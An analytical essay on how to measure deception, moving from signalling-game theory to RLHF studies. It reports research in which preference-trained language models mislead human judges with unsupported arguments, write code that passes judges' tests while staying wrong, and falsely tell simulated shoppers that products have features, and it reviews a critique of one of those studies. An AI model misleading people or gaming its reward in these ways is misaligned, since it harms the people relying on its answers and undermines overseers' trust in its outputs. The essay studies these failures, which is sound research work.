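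Deception is harder to measure when there are three possible answers, because one signal can both inform and misinform. In one of Fallis and Lewis's games, the receiver starts with a probability of 1/3 for each of three states. A signal sent in the second state changes these to 7/9, 2/9 and 0. The signal correctly rules out the third state, but it also makes the true state seem less likely and puts most of the probability on the first, which is false. The log penalty rises from 1.10 to 1.50 and the Brier penalty from 0.67 to 1.21. A chatbot has the same effect when it correctly dismisses one option but recommends another that is wrong.

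Under this test, a sender who leaves the receiver's probabilities unchanged has not misled anyone, however much the sender knew. Some researchers, including Fallis in earlier work, have held that preventing someone from becoming better informed is enough for deception. Fallis and Lewis side with the philosophers who call that keeping someone in the dark rather than deceiving them.

The log score also shows why the mimic firefly's flash stops misleading males once they have adapted to it. Suppose a male gives a 9 per cent chance to a mate being nearby, 1 per cent to a predator and 90 per cent to neither, and then sees a flash that comes from a predator. While mimics are rare, males take almost every flash for a mate's, so the flash might leave him at 99.9 per cent for a mate and 0.1 per cent for a predator. That raises his log penalty from 4.6 to 6.9. Once males have adapted to the actual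 mix of mates and mimics, the same flash leaves him at 90 and 10 per cent. He may well still fly to the predator and be eaten, but his penalty falls to 2.3, so he is better informed than he was before the flash.

That verdict is less secure than Fallis and Lewis suggest. Suppose the male starts with 45 per cent for a mate, 5 per cent for a predator and 50 per cent for neither, and the flash moves him to 90 and 10 per cent as before. The log penalty still falls, from 3.0 to 2.3, but the Brier penalty rises from about 1.36 to 1.62, because most of the probability taken from "neither" goes to "mate", which is false. Fallis and Lewis, who had argued against the Brier rule in an earlier paper, say that nothing in their analysis depends on the choice between the scores. In this case, though, the flash misleads the male by the Brier score but not by the log score.

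Under the log score, there is a general reason why familiarity protects the receiver. By Bayes's rule, a signal m multiplies the probability of the true state s by P(m | s) / P(m). If the receiver knows the sender's strategy, the average improvement in log score over the signals sent in state s is

Σ P(m | s) · ln( P(m | s) / P(m) ),

which is a Kullback–Leibler divergence and so can't be negative. Particular signals may mislead such a receiver, but the sender can't make the receiver less accurate on average in any state. Choices behave similarly: a reader who knows how reliable the answers are does at least as well on average with them as without them, because ignoring them is always an option. If real readers do worse with a chatbot's answers than with none, they are either trusting the answers too much or losing time by reading them.

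### What the sender could have said

Skyrms compares the actual receiver with a fully informed one, which is a very demanding standard. A fully informed receiver always earns the highest payoff available in the true state, so any receiver who earns less has suffered a loss. A signal that raises the receiver's payoff from 6 to 9 still counts as a loss if full knowledge would have brought 10.

The economist Joel Sobel uses a more practical comparison, between the message sent and the others the sender had available. His *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019) distinguishes lying, deception and damage, which people often confuse. A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, given the accepted meaning of the words. Deception concerns what the audience comes to believe, and damage concerns what the audience loses.

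Write μ(· | m) for the receiver's probabilities after message m. When the true state is θ, Sobel calls m deceptive if the sender had another message n, which would have left θ with some probability, such that

μ(· | m) = p · μ(· | n) + (1 − p) · ρ,

where p is less than 1 and ρ is a set of probabilities that gives the truth no chance at all. The beliefs that m produces are then those that n would have produced, diluted with pure falsehood. Take the reader whom the chatbot moved to 45 per cent, and suppose that a better answer would have moved the same reader to 90 per cent. An equal mixture of the better beliefs and complete certainty in the wrong answer gives exactly 45 per cent, so the chatbot's answer was deceptive.

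A message is damaging if another available message would have led the receiver to an act with a higher payoff in the true state. The chatbot's answer meets this definition too, because a reader at 45 per cent picks the wrong option, while a reader at 90 per cent picks the right one. Sobel proves that with only two states, a deceptive message that changes the receiver's best act is always damaging to a receiver who responds optimally, whatever their preferences. With more than two states, the proof needs a stricter definition of deception, in which the better message would have moved the receiver's beliefs straight towards the truth.

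The most honest message in this sense is the one that would have left this particular reader with the most accurate beliefs, which may not be the most literal one. Sobel gives the example of letters of recommendation that overstate a candidate's abilities. If employers expect the exaggeration and discount it, the letters contain lies but deceive nobody, and a literally accurate letter might leave an employer with too low an opinion of the candidate. The most honest message is the right comparison, but it is hard to identify without knowing how readers interpret a chatbot's tone.

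The two baselines give different results for partial disclosure. If a sender tells half of what it knows and the receiver ends up somewhat better informed, Fallis and Lewis do not count the message as misleading. Sobel counts it as deceptive whenever the sender could have told the rest. Consumer law takes a similar position. Sobel notes that under US Federal Trade Commission guidelines, omitting information can be deceptive.

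Sobel has two objections to using the receiver's prior beliefs as the baseline. The first is that a message could then count as deceptive without influencing anybody. For example, a reader might give the true answer a 60 per cent probability, then lower it to 50 per cent on seeing any chatbot answer, whatever its content. Measured from the prior, every answer misleads this reader, even the correct one. The second objection is that the sender may be unable to avoid deceiving, as the chatbot in this example is. Sobel considers it essential that a sender can always choose not to deceive, and proves that this holds under the definition based on alternative messages, as long as their number is finite.

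As Sobel acknowledges, the second problem can't arise in equilibrium, because it requires a receiver whose reactions don't fit the sender's actual behaviour. This defence is weaker for chatbots than for fireflies, because developers keep releasing new models to people who learned their habits from old ones, so readers' reactions normally don't fit the model they are using.

Sobel also points out that silence may be a message. If a chatbot answers nearly everything and then declines one question, the user may infer something from the refusal, and their beliefs will then differ from the prior. A proper no-message baseline needs a reader who never saw the chatbot respond, rather than one it refused to answer.

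A sender can also be worth listening to even if some of their messages are damaging. Sobel describes an adviser with a constant bias towards high figures. The adviser sometimes leads the listener to a worse decision than another message would have, but the listener still prefers this advice to no information.

### Short answers and divided interests

Fallis and Lewis object to Skyrms that revealing the whole truth is often not one of the sender's options. Rate-distortion theory, which Martínez applies in *Deception as Cooperation*, can quantify this limit. It studies the least error possible when a channel carries less information than perfect transmission needs. If a receiver has to match its act to one of three equally likely states, the channel must carry log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for the receiver to always choose correctly. With no communication, the receiver is wrong two-thirds of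 the time.

Suppose the sender has only two signals for the three states. The best it can do is give one state its own signal and use the other signal for the remaining two, so the receiver is right in two states out of three. Compared with full disclosure, the sender causes the receiver a loss a third of the time, even though it is doing all it can. Sobel's definition gives a fairer result, because the shared signal is still the best one available in each of the two states that share it.

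A one-sentence answer about a long story also has to leave out most of what the story contains. If the user asked for one sentence, it is reasonable to compare the answer with the best possible sentence rather than a complete account, which would penalise brevity.

Martínez's main argument is about what counts as fair when sender and receiver want different things. Martínez uses Skyrms's own example of a deceptive game, which has three equally likely states.

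| Receiver's act | State S1 | State S2 | State S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | sender 2, receiver 10 | sender 0, receiver 0 | sender 0, receiver 0 |
| A2 | sender 0, receiver 0 | sender 2, receiver 10 | sender 10, receiver 10 |
| A3 | sender 10, receiver 8 | sender 10, receiver 8 | sender 0, receiver 0 |

The sender wants the receiver to confuse S1 with S2 and settle for A3, while the receiver wants to tell the two apart. Martínez looks for a compromise exactly halfway between each side's best feasible arrangement. Under this compromise, the receiver plays A1 with probability 0.3 and A3 with probability 0.7 in S1; it plays A2 with probability 0.7 and A3 with probability 0.3 in S2; and it always plays A2 in S3. The resulting average payoffs are as follows.

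| Arrangement | Sender's average | Receiver's average |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Full disclosure | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| Martínez's compromise | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| Best for the sender | 10.0 | 8.7 |

The sender can produce the compromise with a signal that it sends 70 per cent of the time in S1 and 30 per cent of the time in S2. In S2 this signal lowers the probability of the true state from 0.33 to 0.30. The receiver plays A3 and gets 8 instead of the 10 it would get with full knowledge, while the sender gets 10 instead of 2. This is deception by Skyrms's definition, and Martínez shows that the signal is also misleading by Fallis and Lewis's test, on both the log and the Brier score. Yet the arrangement treats the two players evenly, and both do much better than they would if the sender stayed silent. Martínez concludes that manipulation can't be identified from individual signals, because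 what matters to the players is the whole channel from states to acts.

This objection applies to scoring signals one at a time, under either baseline, but it is weaker against full disclosure as a standard for chatbots. *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, a forum post, accepts the mathematics but distinguishes a map made to reflect what matters for a decision from one made to control the decision. In an animal species, the sender's interests matter as much as the receiver's, so a compromise between them makes sense. A chatbot's interest in approval does not have the same standing, since the person reading its answer has no reason to accept a worse decision so that the model can earn a higher reward. An answer can legitimately fall short of full disclosure because space is limited, but not because the model is pursuing approval.

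### A sender that does not know the answer

As Artiga and Paternotte argue in *Deception* (2017), any acceptable account of deception has to separate it from error. The most-honest-message baseline has trouble doing this for language models. When a question has two options, the model could always have written the correct one. If it picks the wrong one in good faith and the reader believes it, the answer counts as both deceptive and damaging because a better message was available. Sobel's basic definitions have this result because they assume that the sender knows the true state.

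Sobel sketches an extension for senders with imperfect evidence, in which messages are about what the sender has observed. The most honest message is then an accurate report of that evidence. Suppose a model's evidence gives option A a 60 per cent probability, but option B is correct. The honest report is "probably A, about 60 per cent". A reader who starts at even odds and adopts the model's figure then gives B a probability of 40 per cent. The reader is worse off than with no message and far worse off than with full disclosure. The report counts as non-deceptive only against a baseline tied to the model's evidence. Fallis and Lewis would agree that the report misleads, but could still deny that it deceives if the error doesn't benefit the sender in a way that makes the error recur.

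The extension depends on knowing what evidence the sender had. Sobel imagines a weather forecaster whose information implies a 95 per cent chance of rain but who announces 5 per cent. Sobel would want to call this a lie, but an observer may not be able to document what the forecaster knew. A language model's evidence is somewhere in its billions of parameters. A model trained for correctness can approximate the most honest sender, and Lang and colleagues' policy with the highest true value is the theoretical ideal, but neither necessarily matches the information the tested model had when it answered.

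### Why a clumsy answer is not silence

The no-message baseline avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the sender knows. It also seems easy to approximate with the pre-RLHF model. If that model's output is often rambling or irrelevant, someone who reads it might seem to be in much the same position as someone who has seen no answer.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found otherwise. In the study, people judged answers to reading-comprehension questions that a model gave before and after preference training. When the earlier model was wrong, its argument was often inconsistent. In one case it began by defending one option and finished by defending the other, and the judge noticed. Some of the evidence it invented was nonsensical or unrelated to the answer it was meant to support. Faults like these led the judges to suspect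 that the answer was wrong.

Biologists distinguish a signal from a cue, which Artiga and Paternotte define as something an organism can learn from although it didn't evolve for that purpose. An incoherent argument is a cue, and can be a useful one. Suppose a model chooses correctly between two options half the time, and rambles in 60 per cent of its wrong answers but only 20 per cent of its right ones. A reader with no other information should reject the rambling answers, three-quarters of which are wrong, and accept the others, two-thirds of which are right. The reader will then be correct 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent without the model's answer.

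If training removes the rambling and changes nothing else, the reader can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy falls back to 50 per cent. That is 20 points worse than with the earlier model, but no worse than with silence. Both comparisons are correct, but only the one with the earlier model shows that readers have lost a warning they used to have.

### The coin flip and the reader with only the passage

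Wen and colleagues' results include a real case of such a split. Their judges had three minutes to decide which of two options was right, given the passage and a model's chosen answer with an argument for it. The researchers trained one version of the model with a general reward model, learned from people's preferences between chatbot responses, and another with a task-specific one, learned from human judgements of answers like these. A judge who guessed at random would be wrong 50 per cent of the time.

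| Reward model | Judges' errors before training | Judges' errors after training | Change | After training, compared with a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 40.8% | 48.2% | +7.4 points | 1.8 points better |
| Task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | +15.6 points | 8.5 points worse |

After training with either reward model, the judges did worse than they had with the model before RLHF. They did worse than a coin flip only when the task-specific reward model was used. Someone who took the coin flip as the no-message baseline would therefore find receiver harm in that experiment but not in the one with the general reward model.

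Chance is a poor baseline, though, because the judges had the passage in front of them, and a person with a passage and no answer should beat chance. The scoring is also a problem. Judges could say that they weren't sure, and Wen and colleagues counted this as disagreeing with the model. Someone who was never sure would therefore have an error rate equal to the model's share of correct answers, which need not be 50 per cent. Computing a log or Brier score from the judges' stated confidence wouldn't fix this, because the payment scheme didn't reward accurate probabilities and the researchers warn against treating the figures as such.

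Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested readers on the same kind of question without giving them an answer. Their study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used a draft version of *QuALITY* (2021), the collection of questions about long passages that Wen and colleagues used. The 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between two options. In one condition, they saw only the passage and were right on 62.5 to 70.2 per cent of the questions, depending on how the researchers had selected the wrong option. Their error rate was therefore between about 30 and 38 per cent.

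That is lower than the error rate of Wen and colleagues' judges even before preference training. Taken at face value, the comparison suggests that judges would have done better with no answer than with the earlier model's. It also suggests that the model trained with the general reward, which looked harmless when compared with a coin flip, left them 11 to 18 points worse off than no answer would have. The judges would then be far from the ideal reader, who loses nothing by looking at an answer.

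Those figures are at most a rough indication, because the two experiments used different people, selections of questions and rules for uncertain responses. The time limits also differed, but this may matter less because Parrish and colleagues found almost no difference in performance between limits of 60 and 120 seconds in pilot tests.

Their other conditions show that accuracy depends a lot on the kind of message. When workers also saw short excerpts that writers had picked to support each option, accuracy rose to between 72 and 74 per cent. With the writers' arguments for both options as well, it was slightly lower, at 68 to 72 per cent. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave a selected group of judges up to five minutes. Judges with the passage and excerpts were right 74.8 per cent of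 the time, wrong 17.1 per cent and undecided 8.0 per cent. Those who also had arguments were right 72.8 per cent of the time, wrong 20.4 per cent and undecided 6.8 per cent, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Because the excerpts were a form of help, these results aren't a no-message baseline, but they show that people can answer such questions much better than chance.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) comes closer to the design the question requires, because it compares assisted judges with both a naive judge and an expert one. Every form of assistance in the study improved on the naive judge, including a consultant, which is a model that argues for a single answer whether or not it is correct. As the researchers selected for more persuasive consultants, judges became less accurate, because consultants with wrong answers gained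 persuasiveness faster than those with right ones. A consultant can therefore become more harmful than its earlier version while still being better than no help. Debate between two models did better than consultancy, but its judges reached 75.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.5 per cent for the expert judge, the study's closest equivalent to full disclosure.

Every condition in Wen and colleagues' experiment showed judges a model's answer. *QuALITY* collected five responses per question from readers working under a strict time limit without a model's help, but those readers chose among four options instead of two. A usable no-message baseline would require some of the same judges to answer some of the same two-option questions with the passage and the same three-minute limit, but without an answer from either model.

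## What the main before-and-after experiment found, and the dispute over it

Wen and colleagues trained two small language models against imperfect rewards and paid people to judge answers from before and after the training. They did not ask people to answer the questions unaided. The judges approved more of the models' answers from after training, though hardly more of them were right. Wen and colleagues published the study in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and presented the effect as something that a standard RLHF pipeline produces without anyone intending it. In 2026, three researchers who had set out to build on the code argued in ICLR's blog track that the pipeline was far from standard.

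### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task was reading comprehension, with questions from QuALITY, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues cut each question's four options to two, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose an option and argue for it. The starting model was Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, after SFT on 531 examples of answers with arguments.

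The second task was programming, using APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests. Here the starting point was DeepSeek-Coder-7B after SFT on 2,148 reference solutions.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for question answering, in separate runs. The task-specific one learned from 8,525 human verdicts on answers that came with arguments written by either a person or GPT-4. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and pick the better of two models' outputs.

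Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they based the reward on how their judges worked in a pilot study. The judges wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple. The reward was therefore 1 for a program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS and 0 otherwise, where the easiest tests were the ones that most of the earlier model's programs passed. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between the judges themselves. True correctness had a lower correlation with the verdicts, at 0.49.

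The hypothesis was that a reward learned from people, or modelled on them, shares their weaknesses, so a model that exploits the reward will also mislead people. Misleading people is harder than fooling a scoring program. In older cases of reward hacking, such as summaries that scored well on a standard automatic measure but were barely readable, anyone could see the fault. This study did not use the judges' verdicts on the trained model to train it, so the judges' approval could have fallen.

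### The judges and their pay

Thirty-five people judged the reading-comprehension answers. Wen and colleagues hired them through the freelancing site Upwork, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The researchers had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, but dropped the rest after a trial round, including readers who agreed blindly with the model and programmers who cheated or wrote careless tests. The remaining judges were therefore probably harder to fool than the original group.

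Readers had three minutes per question. Programmers had ten minutes and could write their own tests and run the program on them. Nobody knew which version of the model had produced an answer or saw the same question twice.

Wen and colleagues chose 250 questions for each task: 100 that both versions of the model answered correctly, 100 that both answered incorrectly, and 50 that only one answered correctly. They then reweighted the verdicts so that approval, accuracy and the judges' error rate would reflect the full range of questions.

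Judges gave their confidence that an answer was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, and anything above 50 counted as approval. It would be tempting to treat those figures as beliefs and calculate how far each answer moved them, but the pay makes that unsafe. A proper scoring rule is a payment scheme under which people do best by reporting their true probabilities. For programs, a correct verdict paid $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75 per cent, a wrong one paid $1 and $2 respectively, and "unsure" paid $2. A judge who gives a verdict a probability p of being right can therefore expect

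- 9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p dollars for claiming certainty;
- 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p dollars for claiming 75 per cent;
- 2 dollars for "unsure".

Claiming certainty pays best whenever p is above one-sixth. Even a judge guessing at random would expect $5 for claiming certainty, $3 for 75 per cent and $2 for admitting doubt. In the reading task, a correct verdict paid $3 and any other $1.50, whatever the stated confidence. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage judges from remaining undecided. The approval figures are more reliable because they depend only on which side of 50 per cent a judge chose.

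### Approval rose and accuracy did not

The false positive rates in the table cover only the both-wrong set, the questions that both versions answered wrongly, which keeps the comparison fair.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
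| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Judges whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |
| p-value for that rise | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three runs. Both reading columns use the same starting model. Its false positive rate differs between them at least partly because the both-wrong set also depends on the trained model. That set holds about 100 questions by design, so chance could easily move the difference between two rates by about seven points. Rises of 18 to 24 points are therefore unlikely to be noise.

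The published figures also allow an estimate of the overestimation error, which Wen and colleagues did not calculate. The judges' error rate is the sum of the wrong-but-accepted and right-but-rejected shares, and approval minus accuracy is, as before, the first share minus the second. If accuracy stayed the same, then the change in wrong-but-accepted answers is half the sum of the changes in error rate and approval:

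(15.6 + 6.0) / 2 = 10.8 points with the task-specific reward,

and about 8 points with the general reward and 14 in programming. Every point by which accuracy rose would take half a point off these estimates. Since approval rose as well, all three runs meet Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation, with the earlier model as the reference.

Half the difference between the two changes gives the change in correct answers that judges rejected. That change was close to zero in programming, about -1 point with the general reward, and +4.8 points with the task-specific reward. In the task-specific run, judges accepted more wrong answers and rejected more correct ones, which is how the false positive rate could rise by 24 points while approval rose by only 6.

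A few gullible judges could have produced these results, so Wen and colleagues compared each judge's error rate on the two versions of the model. Most judges made more errors with the trained version. The average increase was significant in every run on a paired t-test, though barely so in programming, which had only ten judges. The judges also did not put in less effort with the trained version. Readers used the full three minutes with both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

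The judges' comments give some idea of how they went wrong. One question asked whether the Belphins, characters in a science-fiction story, were robots or an alien race. Both versions wrongly chose the alien race and quoted the story. The judge who read the earlier model's answer objected that the quoted passage did not rule out robots, but the judge who read the trained model's answer wrote that it "provides the evidence needed".

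In programming, the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five of the judge's tests. The trained model's less readable code may have contributed. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's passed 26.8 per cent of the official APPS tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the earlier model's, but only the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote.

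### The same model trained on the truth

Further training of any kind might have made the answers more convincing, since it gives a model practice at the task and its format. Wen and colleagues tested this in an appendix, with the study's best control. They trained the same starting models again but rewarded only correctness, which meant choosing the right option in reading comprehension and passing every test in programming. People judged these models' answers to 160 of the 250 questions.

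Accuracy rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. Because the starting point was the same and the reward differed, this comparison links the large rise in false positives to what the imperfect rewards reinforced.

The reading half of the control is hard to interpret because the reward depended only on the option chosen, so nothing in training improved the arguments. Judges often found them unconvincing and marked themselves unsure, which counted as disagreement. A low false positive rate could therefore come from arguments too poor to persuade judges of either right or wrong answers, and judges could approve a more accurate model's answers less often than they should have. Programming does not have this problem, because the judges assessed the same programs that the tests scored. There the judges became more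 confident and better calibrated, as one would hope when a model improves.

Wen and colleagues also looked for signs of the effect inside a model, using a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Other researchers had used a probe to detect the bad outputs of a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. That probe scored 99.3 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the preference-trained model. Wen and colleagues conclude that deception planted by researchers may differ in kind from deception that emerges in training. Another possibility is that the preference-trained model could not tell its wrong answers from its right ones, so there was no internal sign of wrongdoing for the probe to find. There is now good reason to think this is true of the reading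 task, at least.

### A tenth of the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), first re-ran the reading experiment with the original code and the general reward model. They reproduced the automatic half of its results, which involved no human judges. The training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained models gave the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question. They then found that the SFT checkpoint that came with the code already answered B 88.5 per cent of the time, which the original researchers had not known.

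The cause was probably that the code cut the stories off at 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage. Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but the code kept less than an eighth of that. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions of each story and check whether the shortened one still settled the question. By this estimate, about 86 to 88 per cent did not. The estimate relies on a language model, and the instructions required the shortened story to settle the answer unambiguously, so some of those extracts may still have held useful clues.

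Even so, the figure leaves little room for the model to improve. A perfect reader who knew the answer to 12 or 14 per cent of the questions and guessed the rest would score 56 or 57 per cent, and the starting model already scored about 52. Wen and colleagues found that approval rose and accuracy did not, but the lack of improvement in accuracy was close to inevitable. If the correctness-trained model learned from the same shortened stories, it also had only a few points to gain, unless the wording of the options hinted at the answer.

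The reward models had even less information. During training they received the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, but not the story, which the human judges always had. The task-specific reward model had also learned from human verdicts without being given the story. Without it, a reward model cannot check a quotation, so it can reward an argument only for how it sounds. Wen and colleagues list these inputs in a table of their training data but don't comment on the omission.

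Chandna and colleagues found milder faults in the programming task. About a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the 384-token limit and had their endings cut off, and the model's programs also had to fit into 384 tokens. A tight limit might favour dense code that people find hard to check. Chandna and colleagues did not test this, and said they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect.

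The critique therefore weakens the programming result less than the reading results. The model could read most of the problems in full, and the reward, though weak, depended on whether the code ran correctly on real tests. But the programming result also had the fewest judges, and its p-value was 0.049.

### Giving the stories back

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the reading experiment. They gave the whole story to both the model and the general reward model. To do this, they replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama-3.1-8B, which can take in 128,000 tokens. They also had the model reason before answering, whereas the original experiment had it answer first and then argue for its answer. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but again shortened the stories for the model and withheld them from the reward model.

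| Run | Story given to the model | Story given to the reward model | Model and order of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Up to 482 tokens | None | Llama 2, answer first | about 52% → about 50% |
| Stories withheld again | Shortened | None | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | stayed near chance |
| Full repair | Whole | Whole | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | 49% → 72% |

With the full repair, reward and accuracy rose together. Chandna and colleagues conclude that the reward hacking had disappeared, and that training that rewards correct answers so strongly would create little incentive for a model to become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

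The run with the stories withheld complicates that conclusion. In their summary, the critics attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but the hacking did not return when they removed the information again. Something else they had changed, either the newer model or the new prompts, was enough to prevent it. They did not test the two separately, and their budget made that hard because each full-story run occupied eight A100 processors for about three days. They could not test the remaining combination, Llama 2 with whole stories, because an average story doesn't fit in the model's context window.

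Chandna and colleagues' test for hacking was also narrower than the question about deception. They looked for a training reward that rises while accuracy falls, but deceptive inflation does not require accuracy to fall, and Wen and colleagues had reported approval rising while accuracy stayed flat. A run in which accuracy stays near chance could pass the test and still leave readers accepting more wrong answers than before. The full repair could do the same, since the trained model still got 28 per cent of the questions wrong. Chandna and colleagues had no human judges, so it is unknown whether people would find those wrong answers more convincing than the earlier model's. They argue, plausibly, that a model must learn to exploit its reward before it can exploit people in the same way, and Wen and colleagues had assumed this too.

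Part of the improvement may also come from a better reward. The repaired reward model was prompted to judge whether the answer was correct, with instructions for recognising quotations that matched the story and distrusting the others. This made the reward much closer to the one used to train the correctness-trained model. The result is good evidence that preference training can make a model more accurate when the reward model has the facts and instructions for using them, but weaker evidence about a reward that reflects what hurried people like.

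Some of the rise in accuracy may also have come from the model learning to finish its answers within the length limit, rather than from understanding the story better. During training, accuracy rose from 36 to 70 per cent. The questions had two options, so 36 per cent is worse than guessing, and early in the run some responses hit the limit before they reached an answer.

Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings with the faults repaired. They expect the task-specific reward to have the same faults, but did not test it. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and add that this has already happened in commercial systems, though those systems learned from their own users' feedback rather than from hired raters. But they think the faults inflated the reported effects, and that the experiment provides little evidence of how strongly ordinary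 RLHF produces them.

### A standard pipeline or a model organism

The forum version of the critique, posted in December 2025, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who ran the original experiment. They describe it as a model organism, which in AI safety means a system built to show a fault so that people can study it, and say the flaws in the rewards were part of the design. They say they did not prompt the model to deceive, fine-tune it on deceptive examples or reward deception as such, and that what it learned went beyond the flaws they had built in. For example, the programming reward used two easy tests, but the trained model's programs also got past tests that people wrote themselves. They argue that a training pipeline should not count as intentionally eliciting misbehaviour just because its reward can be exploited, as human preference models and automatic metrics can.

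They also defend the set-up as realistic. Shortening inputs is common in open-source training software, and only the richest laboratories can afford to train on long texts. The reward model that was not shown the story stood in for human raters who have no time to check a long document, and earlier experiments on debate had also withheld the passage from the judges.

The first part of the reply is fair, because an exploitable reward is very different from an instruction to deceive, and commercial reward models are exploitable too. The second part is less convincing. As the critics point out, software checked the quotations in the debate experiments, and in some conditions an opposing debater could challenge them. The reward model here had neither check. A rater's lack of time also explains only why the reward was weak, not why the model had to answer questions about a story after seeing only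 its opening.

The paper describes its method as a standard pipeline and contrasts it with earlier studies that induced misleading behaviour on purpose. A commenter on the forum had not read it as a model-organism study, and observed that the papers citing it had treated it as a natural example. The commenter thinks the evidence now supports a smaller claim, that RLHF with faulty inputs may produce a misleading model. That claim is about right for the reading task, but it understates the evidence from the programming task, where the faults were milder and nobody has re-run the training.

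### What the difference belongs to

The 24-point rise in false positives after preference training reflects everything that went into the run, including the length of the extracts, the reward model's inputs, the order of answer and argument, and the choice of Llama 2. Even a comparison with the correctness-trained model doesn't fully isolate the effect of rewarding approval. If both trained models worked from the same shortened stories, the comparison shows how the two rewards affected a model that mostly lacked the facts. The same reward might have favoured different behaviour if the facts had been available, as may have happened in the repaired run.

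The dispute also changes the meaning of the starting figures. Before preference training, judges accepted between 41 and 47 per cent of the reading model's wrong answers in the both-wrong set. Because the model was already making unsupported assertions, these figures don't measure how often people fall for honest mistakes. For example, the model might have only the first page of a story when the answer lies on the tenth. Sobel's most honest message, adapted to what the sender has observed, would be that the extract doesn't settle the matter and the odds are about even. The task required an option and an argument, so the earlier model could not say this. It picked B and gave reasons for it, some of them invented.

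The rise after training still leaves the reader worse off, because the later assertions were no better supported and were harder to see through. It measures the difference between a clumsy and a skilful pretence of having read the story. The earlier model could serve as an honest baseline only if its developers first gave it the whole story, let it answer that it didn't know, and checked that it did better than a coin flip when it claimed to know.

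## Other training experiments that measure both the model's gain and the reader's loss

Wen and colleagues' reading model saw less than a tenth of the average story, so their experiment shows little about what a model does when it has the facts. Other researchers have put the facts in the model's prompt, or taken the reward from shoppers, voters and users instead of hired judges. Most started with an assistant that had already been through preference training, which changes what we can conclude from its behavior before the experiment.

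### A shop assistant that can see the stock list

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated online shop. Each customer needs one feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and has three products to choose from. The chatbot can see a table of every product's features, but the customer has to ask the chatbot about them. The customer's payoff is −1 for buying a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a product with the feature, the payoff is the lowest price among the products that have it, divided by the price the customer paid, so the best purchase is worth 1.

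A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers. It compared pairs of chats and chose the more satisfactory one before receiving the outcome of the purchase. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on those choices. Satisfaction rose during training while the customers' payoff fell. For one version of Llama-2, average satisfaction ended at 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and average payoff at −0.71.

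In *Machine Bullshit*, the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied what these chatbots told customers. They took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and made three versions of the stock list. The product had the required feature in one version and lacked it in another, and the third left this unspecified. These are the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Stock list | Chatbot claimed the feature, before training | Chatbot claimed the feature, after training |
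|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way. Its unfounded claims rose from 22.3 to 79.1 per cent when the list did not mention the feature and from 18.8 to 70.9 per cent when the feature was absent.

The table also shows how much a customer should trust the chatbot's claim that a product has the feature. The three versions were equally common, so without advice the chance of the feature is one in three. A claim from the earlier model raises that to 87.5 / (87.5 + 20.9 + 11.8), or 73 per cent, but the same claim after training raises it only to 39 per cent. Under the shop's payoffs, buying the cheapest product makes sense only if the chance is above one half. A customer who knew how the trained model behaved would therefore leave without buying, while one who still put the chance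 at 73 per cent would buy, and about six times in ten the product would lack the feature.

The chatbot had the stock list in its prompt, so ignorance doesn't explain the false claims. Liang and colleagues also asked each model multiple-choice questions about the products and treated the probabilities of its answers as its beliefs. After training, the models' claims to customers followed those beliefs much less closely. They conclude that training weakened the connection between the facts and the model's claims more than it confused the model about the facts.

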